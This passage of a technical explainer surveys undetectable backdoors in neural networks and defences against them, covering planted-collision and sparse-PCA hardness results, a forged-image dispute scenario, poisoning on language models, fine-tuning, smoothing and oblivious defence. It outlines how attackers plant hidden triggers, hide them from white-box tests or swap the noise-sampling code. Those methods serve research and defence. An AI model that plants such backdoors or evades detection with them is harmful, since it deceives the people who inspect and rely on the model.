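Here $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, and $s$ is a secret unit vector with few nonzero coordinates. The trigger pushes the image's features along $s$, and the altered columns pass this signal to the attacker's chosen class.

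Subtracting $w_j$ and dividing by $\tau$ shows why the change is hard to find. The clean columns become standard Gaussian vectors, and the backdoored ones have the same distribution except along $s$, where the variance is $1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Deciding whether such a direction exists is called sparse principal component analysis (PCA) detection. If $s$ has 20 nonzero coordinates out of 400, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of positions. The proof turns any backdoor detector into a sparse PCA detector by adding the sparse PCA samples to a classifier's weights and running the backdoor detector on the result.

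By the theorem, if sparse PCA detection is hard at the chosen noise levels, the advantage of every efficient white-box test tends to zero as the layers get wider. The theorem also requires that the original classifier assigns most of its labels by a clear margin and that the Gaussian noise is too small to change them, which ensures that the comparison model is clean.

The theorem implies little about networks of a particular size. With the noise alone, ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was 94.3% accurate on photographs of house numbers, but the backdoor lowered that to 85.2% on average. Anyone who knew the clean figure could usually detect a drop that large with 1,000 labelled images. The backdoor was much less noticeable in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. Three trigger-reconstruction methods had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the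 experiments, about what chance alone would give with only ten models of each kind per experiment.

### A planted solution in the first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors escape even tests with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.
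- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training leaves $A$ unchanged.
- The later layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.

The secret is a vector $z$ of +1s and −1s for which $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input hardly changes the output, because $A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$. The backdoor gives two distant inputs nearly the same output, but it can't make the network produce a chosen target.

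The attacker picks $z$ first and then draws each row of $A$ from a Gaussian restricted to vectors almost perpendicular to $z$. This procedure favours matrices with many solutions $z$. If half of all matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110, it would pick a matrix with 110 solutions 55% of the time. Most of the proof shows that the number of solutions hardly varies when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, so this bias almost disappears.

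The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This part needs no cryptographic assumption. A lattice assumption is needed only to show that nobody without $z$ can efficiently find collisions nearly as close. The theorem puts the key holder's collisions closer by a factor of at least the order of

$$\frac{\alpha^{k}\, 2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{n}\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\, \gamma^{k-1}} ,$$

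where $k$ is the number of layers, $\alpha$ the slope that the network applies to negative values, $\gamma$ a limit on how unevenly a layer stretches different directions, and $\varepsilon$ any small positive number.

With $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, the factor is about $10^{27}$ before allowing for the later layers and the unknown constants. Ten layers with the common slope of 0.01 reduce it to about $10^7$, even if they stretch all directions equally.

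Bogdanov and colleagues also give an efficient test that has a small advantage over guessing. It adds up the squares of all entries in $A$. In this example, planting $z$ lowers the expected sum from 1,000,000 to about 999,900, while the sum's standard deviation is about 1,400. The test would classify about 51.4% of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their demonstration on clothing photographs used a first layer with $m$ = 256 and $n$ = 784. At that size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem gives almost no assurance that the backdoor is hidden. They suggest that efficient tests may miss even statistically detectable backdoors, but they don't prove it.

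They also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction with cosines. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network more effectively than inputs made with the key do.

### What carries over to diffusion models

The white-box theorems don't transfer directly to Stable Diffusion, because the first layer of its denoiser is trained and expands 4 channels to 320 instead of compressing them. A collision would also be of little use to Ben, since the hash determines his starting noise and he can't add a secret vector to Ana's.

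Choudhary and colleagues' result is closer, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder and denoiser both contain fully connected layers. However, their proof needs a clean comparison model that assigns almost exactly the same labels as the original. An image generator has no labels, and noise in its weights changes every picture slightly. A similar theorem for image generators would need a definition of how much change still counts as clean, and the attacker would have to steer a generation that takes dozens of steps. Choudhary and colleagues test only image classifiers and leave other tasks as an open question. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern networks, but it lacks a full white-box proof and presents undetectability as a conjecture.

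The black-box construction should carry over more easily, because its proof doesn't depend on the output being a label. With a deterministic sampler, an attacker could add a signature check on the prompt, and nobody could find a triggering prompt through queries alone.

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) replaces the software function that draws the Gaussian noise, so inspecting the weights can't reveal the attack.

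### A verifier who knows the prompt

The definitions of undetectability assume that the tester has never seen a triggered input. In a dispute, Ben has to submit his inputs, so the adjudicator can run the model on those exact inputs, however well the backdoor is hidden in the weights. Even a tiny total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models does not protect Ben, because it limits only what a tester can learn without the attacker's key, and Ben may have used the key to choose his prompt.

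The certificate depends on the chance-match probability for the disputed prompt. The adjudicator can measure that probability by sampling the model as it is, without deciding whether it has a backdoor.

A forger also faces a conflict between hiding the trigger and using it. A backdoor can stay hidden from a tester who knows the prompt and queries the model only if the noise that triggers it is extremely rare. But Ben can only reach the target by trying different inputs to the hash. If the trigger were a secure signature in the noise, a random draw might contain one less than once in $2^{128}$ tries, so Ben would never find one. If a target is common enough for Ben to find, the adjudicator can find it too, though this might take millions of images instead of the usual few thousand.

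Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove a loosely related result about inputs designed to fool a model. They construct a generative task for which, under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every model published in advance with the same training budget. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors, but an adjudicator has a similar advantage because they act after the forger has committed to a claim.

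### Defences that don't need detection

#### Fixing the model before a dispute

A provider can publish a timestamped hash of the weights and the sampling software. If Ana takes her photograph after that date, nobody can have trained it into the model. This follows from the order of events and needs no experiment to support it. The hash doesn't help with older pictures, and a backdoor could get around it by reading a description of the target image from the prompt. Requiring a short, readable prompt would leave little room for such a description.

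#### Trusted training records

A trainer can also prove that the training ran as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof must cover the random numbers, because their white-box attacks tamper with nothing else. Bogdanov and colleagues' attack also tampers only with the random numbers. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also suits only customers who can specify the training algorithm, not those who rely on the trainer's expertise.

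Poisoned data can produce a backdoor even when training is carried out correctly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can learn to recognise the triggers of such a backdoor if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. The training procedure must then be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn to recognise triggers about equally well.

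Kaneko's experiments on four language models are consistent with this. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. Reconstruction still requires the defender to collect enough labelled triggers, and the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a model has one.

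#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the suspect model further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the altered layers for 20 passes over a set of clean images 1% as large as the training set. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
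|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass even where the backdoor survived, so recovered accuracy is a poor sign that the backdoor is gone. The problem is worse in theory, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent never changes it. But a user would probably notice that further training had no effect.

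Another option is *smoothing*, which averages the model's outputs over slightly noisy copies of the input. It neutralises triggers that are small compared with the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Smoothing also suits classifiers better than image generators, because averaging several images produces a blurred one.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model at random points far from the suspicious input. Its introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 45, the method draws a random number, say 80, and queries the program for 30 + 80, which is 10 modulo 100, and for 45 − 80, which is 65. It then queries 10 + 65, which gives 75. All three answers are correct together at least 55% of the time, so repeating this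 with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the right sum almost every time. An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting the answer to 30 + 45, because the method doesn't query that sum directly.

They prove similar guarantees for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. The defender only needs to query the model, and the guarantees hold even for cryptographically undetectable backdoors. But the corrected answers can be much less accurate than most of the model's own answers. In the basic method for linear functions of $n$ inputs, most of the model's answers must be 20$n$ times as accurate as the corrected answer, a factor of about 330,000 for 16,384 inputs.

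The method also needs a known relation between the correct answer for one input and the correct answers for others. Nobody has identified such a relation for image generators, which turn a prompt and starting noise into a picture, so these guarantees don't yet extend to them.
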